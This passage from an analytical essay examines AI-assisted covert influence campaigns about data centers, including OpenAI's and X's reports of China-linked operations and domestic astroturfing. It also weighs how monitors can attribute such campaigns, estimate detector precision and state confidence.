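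The site's subjects also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which could explain part of the change, but the increase in articles about guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

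To test whether the AI-written articles were as persuasive as the older ones, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale. With only ten articles from each period, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference in persuasiveness.

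Wack and colleagues did not count persuasion techniques before and after the switch. The later articles are rewrites of known originals, so researchers could label the techniques in both versions and measure what the rewriting added or removed.

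## Covert campaigns about AI and data centers

Icard and colleagues learned what CopyCop's operators wanted only because a model had left its instructions in an article. A company that runs a model can read the instructions in its own records. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) describes two campaigns, both probably from China, that the company found among its users.

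### Electric bills, tariffs and stolen data

OpenAI called one of the campaigns "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for short English comments and images about the cost of electricity. Several examples concern capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The operators asked for comic strips about a regional newspaper's report on rising auction prices. They told ChatGPT to blame data centers and AI, and to argue that ordinary households would ultimately pay. Accounts on X, probably fake, posted the results next to links to genuine news stories.

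The same operators addressed Chinese people living abroad. Posing as immigrants, students, mothers and clerks in the United States, they tried to get a former Chinese police officer living there to criticise the country. They also asked ChatGPT for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, which it refused to write.

The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The operators wanted President Trump in the cartoons but no image of China or its leader, Xi Jinping. They often ordered comments in bulk, with a character limit and a colloquial tone. Many of the comments were unrelated to technology, and some repeated antisemitic claims about who controls public opinion.

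From late 2025, another set of X accounts complained that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered. None of these accounts appeared to post text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had to link them to "Tech and Tariffs" by their behaviour. OpenAI calls the complaints entirely false. It is probably right, but the accounts are accusing OpenAI itself, and outsiders can't inspect its systems.

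### The evidence for each finding

| Finding | Evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The "Bandwagon" operators were probably in China | Prompts in Simplified Chinese, and VPNs (services that hide a user's location) | No |
| They tried to hide their coordination | Work reports that they uploaded to ChatGPT or had it edit | No |
| ChatGPT produced posts that appeared on X | OpenAI's records of its output, and the posts themselves | Only the posts |
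| "Tech and Tariffs" probably served the Chinese Communist Party's interests | Police terminology in the prompts, and a user who called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform | No |
| The data-theft accounts probably belonged to the same network | Shared reposts and quotes, and similar account histories | Partly, since X appears to have suspended the accounts |

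The work reports are unusually direct evidence of intent. One explains how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. It also proposes combining ordinary posts with paid advertising and testing which subjects and formats work. But the reports show only what the team planned or wanted a manager to believe, and OpenAI's examples of the finished data center posts all come from X, not Facebook.

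The link to the data-theft accounts depends on public behaviour. One of those accounts reposted a ChatGPT-generated "Tech and Tariffs" post about American intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks. Separately, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. Strangers often quote the same popular post, so OpenAI checked every account that quoted this one, and all of them looked fake. That makes coincidence less likely, although some signs of a fake account, such as few followers and few posts, also fit a genuine new user.

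OpenAI is less certain about the sponsors. It thinks the "Bandwagon" operators belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, but it names neither the company nor the clients and doesn't explain how it identified them. It could not establish which institution the "Tech and Tariffs" operators worked for. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a summary by the think tank FDD, nevertheless describes the operators as "working on behalf of Beijing". Provincial governments are part of the Chinese state, but having them as clients doesn't show that the central government ordered the campaign.

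OpenAI caught the operators because they used ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026). An operator who runs a downloadable model on a private computer leaves nothing in OpenAI's records. In February 2026, OpenAI had reported that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese models that can be run this way. The two campaigns may therefore be the work of careless operators, and we can't infer from them how many others exist.

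### X's announcement in August

On 27 August, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), the posts covered electricity prices and strain on the grid, and included cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense.

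The campaign X reported was probably the same one OpenAI had reported in June. TechSpot noticed that at least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's report. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a group at Clemson University that tracks online disinformation, looked for the posts. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how he searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag in X's screenshots, in an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. He considers the posts "very, very clearly connected" to OpenAI's case.

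The search covered a single hashtag, so it could have missed other posts by the 200 accounts. X could settle the matter by releasing its data. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta, a former researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalls that Twitter used to release such data. In 2022, it gave outside researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84% had no likes. X has not said how many people saw the data center posts, or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

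That silence makes it easier to exaggerate. Chris Stewart, a former congressman who founded the AI-safeguards nonprofit Public First Action, told Deseret News (2026) that the number was "probably 200,000" rather than 200. According to X's own figures, the share of accounts that posted about AI and energy was one in a thousand.

### Would the wording have exposed them?

OpenAI published descriptions and screenshots rather than a full collection of posts, so any marking of their rhetorical elements is approximate.

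| Element | "Data Center Bandwagon" | "Tech and Tariffs" | Data-theft claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Rising electric bills | American dominance, though mostly as an accusation | Stolen personal data |
| Ordinary-person story | Cartoon families opening their bills | None described | Users whose lives had suffered |
| Authority | Links to news reports, but no expert described | None described | None described |
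| Endorsement | None described | None described | None described |

"Data Center Bandwagon" seems to have suggested popular support through its fake accounts rather than by using the bandwagon technique in its text. When several apparent Americans make the same complaint, readers may conclude that many people agree, even though no post lists any supporters. The appeal to the ordinary person also came partly from the personas behind the accounts. Software that labels one post at a time would miss both the apparent agreement and the personas.

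The remaining text contains a worry about bills and a link to the news. A resident who shared the same article and complained about her own bill would get the same labels, so the combination is very weak evidence of a covert campaign. Fact-checking would not have helped much either. The posts concerned PJM, a large American grid operator whose independent market monitor had studied an earlier auction. According to Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026), the monitor concluded that demand from data centers, together with flaws in the market's design, was the main reason for higher prices. That finding gives the complaint a factual basis, though it doesn't establish how much any household pays.

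A detector of AI-generated text would have had only short comments to judge. A monitor could not have built reliable rhetorical profiles of the accounts in Linvill's spreadsheet, because each posted only two or three times before X suspended it. OpenAI's models apparently did not write the posts with the most personal storytelling, which complained about stolen data.

The most useful term in the posts was the hashtag "capacityauction", which isn't persuasive but is rare enough to connect accounts, much like the obscure web page in the network example. However, Linvill knew to search for it only because X had published the screenshots. Energy traders or journalists might also use the hashtag, and an archive of suspended accounts can't show how often they do.

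Shared links need the same caution. One article that X identified came from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. Its publisher told the Free Beacon (*Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*) that the site had no relationship with the accounts and had not arranged the promotion. Anyone can share a public article, so the link is evidence about the accounts rather than the site.

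### Foreign interference and real opposition

Politicians and investors have made much larger claims than OpenAI. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum attributed some of the local opposition to "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind Stratos, a giant data center planned in Utah, said that a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah was working for the Chinese government and was funded with millions of dollars from the Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that NPR journalists checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. The group denies the accusation, and O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions.

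Industry groups offered more specific evidence in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). They had catalogued anti-data-center posts from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and a Facebook page called "Indiana Life" that had 44,000 followers and was run from Bangladesh. They believe China and its proxies drive many such posts, but admit they can't say how many.

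None of these examples shows a link to China. People abroad also have opinions about billionaires and data centers, and one of the posts repeated complaints that the New York Times had reported. "Indiana Life" is more suspicious because its name suggests a local page, but Dina Sadek, an analyst at the social media research company Graphika, says in WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* that pages like this may exist only to make money. If so, the owner is misleading readers to earn advertising revenue, and posts about data centers because the subject attracts clicks.

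By June 2026, Graphika had followed the debate on several platforms for a year and found no large or organised foreign operation. The two possible exceptions were this kind of Facebook page and a network of accounts that had AI-generated avatars and occasionally mentioned American technology companies. Graphika concluded that Americans were leading the online opposition. Linvill's group had not found much either. Linvill told NPR that Chinese state media were more interested in promoting China's own data centers, though he could not rule out secret payments to influencers.

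A Bitcoin Policy Institute report claimed to have found a wider campaign involving Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American left-wing groups. Part of its evidence was that Chinese state media had covered protests and rising energy costs. American newspapers covered them too, so this coverage does little to show covert direction.

Polls show that most Americans oppose new data centers in their area. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adult US citizens between 16 June and 19 July 2026. Novaknown reports that 61% were opposed, up from 49% in March, including majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%). In a Gallup poll in May, 71% were opposed.

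The timing also makes the "Bandwagon" posts a poor explanation for the rise in opposition. The posts that Linvill found all date from January, and almost nobody saw them, but opposition rose by 12 points after the March survey. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who froze data center construction in his state, said he had listened to his constituents and that his decision had nothing to do with China.

OpenAI reached a conclusion similar to the independent researchers'. It found no evidence that "Data Center Bandwagon" had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and it put "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which grades operations by how far they spread. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said the debate existed before the operation tried to interfere in it.

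OpenAI has a stake in how people see opposition to data centers. OpenAI and the investment company SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, and OpenAI has leased a large data center site in Texas. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has companies that depend on data centers. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a large technology company with a vested interest. I would still accept OpenAI's main finding, partly because the company played down the campaign's effect when exaggerating it would have served its interests. But the claims about who employed the operators depend entirely on records that only OpenAI holds.

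China may well try again. OpenAI cites a precedent from 2022, when fake accounts in a Chinese network attacked Lynas, an Australian company that planned a rare earths plant in Texas. The network later attacked two other companies that competed with China's rare earths industry. This precedent makes a motive plausible, but it doesn't establish who wrote a particular post about an electric bill.

### Paid and organised messages at home

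American campaigns about AI don't always reveal who is behind them either. Build American AI began with ordinary, disclosed advocacy, as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fundraising committee that supports the AI industry. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported Build American AI's plan to spend millions on advertisements for federal rather than state regulation.

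Build American AI's influencer campaign did not disclose its funding. According to itbb's *The Influence Machine*, in April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. The agency wanted influencers with left-of-centre audiences. Build American AI provided the brief, whose sample scripts warned that China was stealing American jobs. One script ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Because the campaign hid its backers, it fits the definition of an influence operation even if the influencers believed what they said.

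These videos are rhetorically much like "Data Center Bandwagon", since both present an economic fear in the voice of an ordinary American. A technique label doesn't distinguish the influencers, who are real people, from the Chinese operators' fake personas.

Critics also overstated part of this case. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) names OpenAI and Palantir as funders. Both companies deny giving money to either group, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*. AI executives and investors fund Leading the Future, but the executives' donations don't make their companies funders.

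The Tech Oversight Project makes its accusations under its own name, as does Public First Action when it calls for AI safeguards. But a group with a public name, as Build American AI had, may also pay for messages that don't carry that name.

Organised letters raise a different problem, because their signers are supposed to be speaking for themselves. The city council in Lansing, Michigan, received 12 letters supporting a data center before a hearing in February 2026. A pseudonymous blogger examined the email headers, which record a message's route, and reported in Rhinoceros' *Lansing* (2026) that all 12 came through a commercial platform that sends prewritten letters for its users. The local Chamber of Commerce linked to the campaign from its homepage, so the organising was at least partly public.

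The platform had seven versions of the letter for different groups, including union members, small business owners and fiscal conservatives. An analyst who compared the letters' rhetoric might have taken this variety as a sign that people wrote them independently. The headers showed that the letters came from the same source, but not whether the signers believed what they sent.

Consent is the main issue in New Mexico, where developers want to build Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI. In *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission*, Bowling (2026) interviewed three residents who had told the project's canvassers that they opposed it or had doubts. The canvassers asked for their email addresses, and soon afterwards each resident received thanks for a public comment supporting the project. All three comments were the same letter about jobs and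 investment. Oracle says its canvassers submit comments only for residents who agree.

The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then analysed all 17,419 comments on the project's air quality permit. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise*, reports three suspicious patterns:

| Comments | Number | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| The same letter in support | 10,000–10,600 | About 9,000 internet addresses, most with one comment each |
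| Mostly opposed | About 4,700 | 17 internet addresses |
| In the names of officials, local governments and organisations | 22 | One computer |

If these groups don't overlap, only about 2,100 to 2,700 comments fall outside them. The opponents' comments look more suspicious by internet address, averaging 276 per address, but an advocacy website that submits comments for its supporters could produce the same pattern with everyone's consent. The supportive letters came from thousands of addresses, as independent comments would, but those are the letters residents have disowned. Torrez said his analysis does not establish who was responsible for any particular comment or their intent. He asked the state to preserve the internet addresses and submission times, and to treat the flagged comments as unverified.

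In a separate dispute, New Mexico's ethics commission has sued Elevate New Mexico, accusing it of breaking the state's lobbying law, Source NM reports. The anonymous out-of-state company is behind a large campaign of mailers and online ads for Project Jupiter. Readers of the ads could not tell who was paying for them.

AI authorship matters little in these disputes, as in the California case. Planning Magazine reports that the air-quality agency there became suspicious after examining the emails' language and metadata, and that it contacted about 175 of the supposed senders and got five replies. The agency is now considering a check that a human is submitting each comment, but this would not stop a canvasser who has a real resident's name and email address.

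## What monitors can conclude from each kind of evidence

New Mexico's attorney general could group the Project Jupiter comments by IP address because the state had kept the addresses. Someone with only the text would have seen thousands of letters and no sign of where they came from. Similarly, the conclusions that monitors can draw about covert campaigns on social media depend largely on whose records they can access.

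### Who sees what

An AI company can see users' instructions to its model, the model's output, and details of the account. It can therefore be close to certain that its own model wrote a post, but it cannot track the text once the user copies it elsewhere. In May 2024, OpenAI said that none of five operations it had removed had reached a substantial audience. Farooq asked how the company could be confident of that when the operations had posted on X, Telegram, Facebook, Medium and other sites.

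A social media platform sees logins, devices and internet addresses, including those of accounts it has suspended. It can use these to connect two accounts that have never posted the same link or phrase, but it usually can't tell which model wrote their posts, if any did. Outside researchers mostly have the public posts.

| Question | AI company | Platform | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
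| Is the message trying to persuade? | Yes, and the prompt may state the aim | Yes | Yes |
| Did AI write it? | Yes, if its own model did | Rarely | Sometimes, if the text is long |
| Are the accounts acting together? | Partly, if one user writes for many accounts | Often | Sometimes, from links, timing and wording |
| Who is behind it? | Often the operator, rarely the sponsor | Often the operator, rarely the sponsor | Rarely, without leaks or financial records |

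None of the three normally sees who paid. In the case of John Mark Dougan's fake news sites, confirmation came only from a hack.

### What outsiders can obtain

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request data from very large platforms, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to a platform for data that is already public, such as a searchable collection of posts. Under Article 40(4), they can request data that only the platform holds, but a national regulator must vet them first.

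Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. That excludes most journalists and every company that sells threat reports. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of posts about American data centers would probably have to show a connection to Europe.

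Access to public data depends heavily on the platform. In *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*, Bruns (2026) reports that X rejected about three quarters of the applications tracked by the DSA40 Collaboratory, a German project, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Some platforms gave reasons for rejection that the law doesn't allow. Researchers who got data repeatedly found it incomplete when they compared it with posts they had collected themselves. If the missing posts include those of suspended accounts, a monitor will underestimate how much of a debate came from an operation.

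Vetted access has been slower still. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received an answer on 19 February. The application had failed on five of seven points, including proof that the team was independent of commercial interests (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). By 19 May, regulators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026), but no researcher had obtained any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, regulators had still not approved any requests (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

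Two deadlines early in 2027 could improve matters. In July, the European Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researchers' access, having already fined the company under the Digital Services Act (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

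The second deadline gives ChatGPT and Reddit until January to meet the stricter duties for very large services (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Those duties include giving researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In principle, a vetted researcher could then ask OpenAI for records that nobody outside the company has seen. But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and it is unclear whether a request could cover a banned account's prompts.

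Several US bodies that looked for foreign campaigns have closed or shrunk. The Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff in 2024. The FBI disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation two months later. The FBI was still without its task force in June 2026, when, Axios reports, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the bureau and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign propaganda against data centers.

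### Finding 10,000 posts in a million

Even with good data, a monitor can flag mostly unrelated posts when an operation's posts are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million posts are about data centers and 10,000 of them belong to an operation. A text detector flags 80% of the operation's posts and 5% of the others. That makes 8,000 correct flags and 49,500 false ones, so only 13.9% of the 57,500 flagged posts belong to the operation.

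A 5% false positive rate is optimistic, because any flagged post from outside the operation counts as a false positive, including one that a resident wrote with a chatbot. If a fifth of the other posts were AI-written, and the detector caught 80% of those too while still flagging 5% of the human-written ones, it would flag 198,000 posts from outside the operation and its precision would be 3.9%.

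A second signal could be membership of a group of accounts that repeatedly post within a minute of each other. If it flags 70% of the operation's posts and 1% of the others, and is independent of the text detector, the posts flagged by both will consist of 5,600 from the operation (70% of 8,000) and 495 innocent ones (1% of 49,500). This raises precision to 91.9%.

Likelihood ratios give the same answer. The text detector's ratio is 80/5, or 16, and the second signal's is 70/1. Their product is 1,120, which turns starting odds of 1 to 99 into about 11.3 to 1.

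The multiplication is only valid if the signals are independent, and in a heated dispute they may not be. Hundreds of residents might post chatbot-polished letters on the evening before a council vote. Their letters would trigger the text detector because of the polish and the second signal because of the timing, even though the residents were sincere.

Suppose every false alarm comes from the tenth of innocent posts (99,000) that concern that vote. The text detector flags half of these posts, and the second signal flags a tenth. Across all innocent posts, the false positive rates are still 5% and 1%. But the number of innocent posts flagged by both signals rises from 495 to 4,950, and precision drops to 53.1%.

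| Rule for flagging a post | Operation posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector alone | 8,000 | 49,500 | 13.9% |
| Both signals, independent | 5,600 | 495 | 91.9% |
| Both signals, false alarms all from one heated topic | 5,600 | 4,950 | 53.1% |
| Either signal, independent | 9,400 | 58,905 | 13.8% |

Before relying on the combination, a monitor can check for this problem by measuring the second signal's false positive rate among genuine posts that the text detector has already flagged. If that rate is 10% instead of 1%, the third row of the table applies.

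Requiring both signals also misses 4,400 of the operation's posts. To find as many of the operation's posts as possible, a monitor might flag those that trigger either signal, then have people check them. At 30 seconds a post, checking would take about 570 hours, compared with 51 hours for the posts that trigger both independent signals.

### Where a rhetorical profile helps

Rhetoric can't prove a post's origin, but measuring it can help reviewers find more of an operation's posts in the time they have. Suppose authority and fear appear together in 30% of the operation's posts and 6% of the others, and a team has time to read 5,000 of the million posts. A random 5,000 would include about 50 from the operation. If the team chose at random from the posts that contain the pair, it would find about 240. The other 4,760 would not be from the operation, so no one, including reviewers, should treat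 selection as evidence against a post's author.

Profiles are more informative once other evidence has identified an operation's accounts and who runs them. A monitor can then record which themes the accounts write about in each language and which rhetorical elements they use to present those themes. If the accounts stop writing about electric bills and start telling stories about polluted wells, local officials could prepare accurate information about water before the stories spread.

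Such a change has to be larger than chance would produce. Suppose a known network publishes 200 posts a week, and the share that appeal to fear rises from 20% to 35%. If the posts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 percentage points, so the 15-point rise is unlikely to be chance. But if each week's 200 posts are reworded versions of ten drafts, the effective sample is closer to ten and the standard error is about 20 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

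The monitor should also measure ordinary accounts in the same weeks. If their fear appeals rose by 15 points too, a new electricity tariff is a more likely explanation than a new instruction to the operators. Using the same classifier in both weeks helps because its errors will then affect both measurements similarly.

### DISARM and the Breakout Scale

Teams that investigate operations need a common vocabulary to compare their cases. The DISARM Project maintains a framework that gives each type of action a code and assigns it to a stage, such as "Develop Narratives" or "Establish Legitimacy". It also links many actions to ways of detecting or blocking them. DISARM calls these actions techniques, but most are things operators do that a reader can't recognise from a message alone. The table applies four of the codes to OpenAI's account of "Data Center Bandwagon".

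| DISARM code | Action | Possible match in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| T0003 | Leverage existing narratives | Posts repeated a complaint about electric bills that Americans were already making |
| T0007 | Create inauthentic pages and groups | Operators posed as Americans on accounts that were probably fake |
| T0015 | Create hashtags | Doubtful, because "capacityauction" may have existed already |
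| T0020 | Trial content | A work report proposed testing subjects and formats |

Assigning a DISARM code can require evidence from outside the text, which labelling the text does not. The invented engineer's warning would be an appeal to authority even if he were real. It matches code T0009, for fake experts, only if an operator made him up, so someone has to establish that before applying the code.

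Monitors can use DISARM to describe an operation, but not to weigh the evidence that one exists. Some of its codes cover ordinary campaigning, including fundraising and targeted advertisements. A local group opposed to a data center could match several of them, so a count of matching codes would be a poor test of whether a group is running a covert operation.

OpenAI used the Breakout Scale to grade the spread of "Tech and Tariffs". Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, designed the scale to use only data that investigators can observe and verify from the moment a post appears. It has six categories:

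1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media repeat its content.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

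An analyst has to distinguish news coverage that amplifies a campaign's posts from coverage that exposes the campaign. National newspapers covered "Data Center Bandwagon" after OpenAI and X reported it, but that coverage doesn't mean its posts had spread beyond their original audience.

The scale measures reach because investigators rarely have evidence of changed minds. Brookings, the think tank that published it, presents this as an advantage. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that measuring reach isn't enough, since influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would have happened anyway. If almost nobody saw a post, monitors can still conclude that it didn't change many minds, but wide reach doesn't show that it changed any.

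Low reach is less reassuring when an operation doesn't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the scale for operations meant to go viral but finds it limited for others. The 20,000 emails to California's air-quality agency, for example, had to reach only one board. If they were an influence operation, they might belong in the first category or the sixth, depending on whether they caused the board's decision, which nobody knows.

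### Stating confidence in an attribution

People can mean very different things by words such as "probably", so US intelligence agencies have a written standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which separates likelihood from confidence. "Likely" and "probably" mean a chance of 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence describes how good the evidence is, including the number and quality of the sources. An analyst might think a campaign was likely Chinese because its prompts were in Simplified Chinese, but have low confidence because one new fact could reverse the judgement.

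Companies don't have to follow this standard. When OpenAI wrote that the accounts promoting the International Burke Institute "very likely" originated in Russia, it may not have meant a probability of 80–95%. Microsoft's low, moderate and high ratings may also differ in meaning from another company's. A report is easier to judge if it defines its terms and lists the evidence that would change its conclusion.

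Each part of an attribution needs its own confidence rating. For "Data Center Bandwagon", an outside reader could reasonably have high confidence that ChatGPT produced some of the posts, moderate confidence that the operators were in China, and low confidence that the private company and provincial clients OpenAI suspects were involved. A single rating for the whole case would make the sponsor's identity seem as certain as the use of ChatGPT. Similar rhetoric should raise any of these ratings only slightly, because it is easy to copy.

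### The cost of each kind of error

How sure a monitor needs to be depends on what happens next. Let F be the cost of acting against an innocent post and M the cost of leaving an operation's post alone. If p is the probability that the post belongs to the operation, acting costs (1 − p)F on average and leaving it alone costs pM. Acting is therefore better when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a missed post, the monitor should be more than 90% sure before making one. The two signals together just meet that threshold if they are independent, but fall far short if both react to the same heated topic. An unnecessary human review does far less harm than a false accusation. If it does a twentieth as much harm as a missed post, the threshold is just under 5%, which the text detector's 13.9% exceeds.

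The harm from an unsupported accusation is harder to quantify, and it can affect a whole movement. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that Kevin O'Leary called the evidence that organisers of the Stratos protests were Chinese proxies "irrefutable", later said there was "no evidence", and now faces a defamation lawsuit. Richards argues that the accusation is attractive because officials and investors can more easily dismiss opponents whom people associate with a foreign state.

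More careful work can have a similar effect. The security company Alethea catalogued foreign posts about American data centers, and the New York Times reported its findings in July 2026. Richards accepts that the posts are real but objects to how the analysis groups them. Much of the material was accurate American journalism that foreign outlets had translated or reposted, often for readers outside the United States. It included thermal footage of data centers that the American broadcaster PBS had already shown. If a monitor counts this material as foreign influence along with fabricated stories, the total will be large, and a resident who shares the PBS footage will appear to be repeating propaganda.

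Flagging letters can also harm people who sincerely support AI projects. The New Mexico attorney general flagged supportive letters from residents, some of whom may have meant what they wrote, and officials may now give their views less weight.

The harm from missed operations is less visible. The false story about President Zelensky's yachts, for example, reached the US Congress. In a permit dispute, fake comments can drown out real residents without anyone complaining, because people whose names appear on them may never find out. Monitors also can't count the operations they failed to notice, so having many more false accusations than known misses doesn't show that they are being too aggressive.

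### Publishing early or waiting

OpenAI's reports are the clearest case for publishing early. The company described "Data Center Bandwagon" while the campaign still had almost no audience, and that description later helped TechSpot and Darren Linvill put X's announcement in context. If OpenAI had waited until the campaign was popular, this context would have come only after the campaign had done damage.

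Alethea also warns against delay, saying that foreign activity could stall permits and radicalise opposition if nobody deals with it. But the company told Richards that its analysis did not try to measure impact, which weakens the warning. The warning supports publishing the accounts and their posts early, but not claiming that they are changing the debate.

In the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, Josh Goldstein, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, warns that exposing an operation can itself reduce public trust, which is what some states want. Goldstein still considers it critical that companies track covert networks. Operators who lose their accounts on one platform tend to move to another, so platforms, academics and independent investigators all need to know what to look for.

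Richards makes the stronger case for waiting, at least before drawing conclusions about influence, because readers remember a broad claim more easily than its limits. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) reported that OpenAI described the argument over AI as "a legitimate debate". But after X's announcement, Axios put the headline "China is secretly fueling America's data center rage" on an article that called domestic opposition "very real".

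Investigators can share account names, posts and view counts early, starting with other platforms if the operators might delete the evidence. Others can check these facts, and the view counts make it harder to exaggerate the campaign's reach. Investigators can usually wait to name a sponsor until they have financial records or private messages, because a wrong name is hard to take back. New Mexico's attorney general did something similar, publishing the suspicious patterns without accusing anyone.
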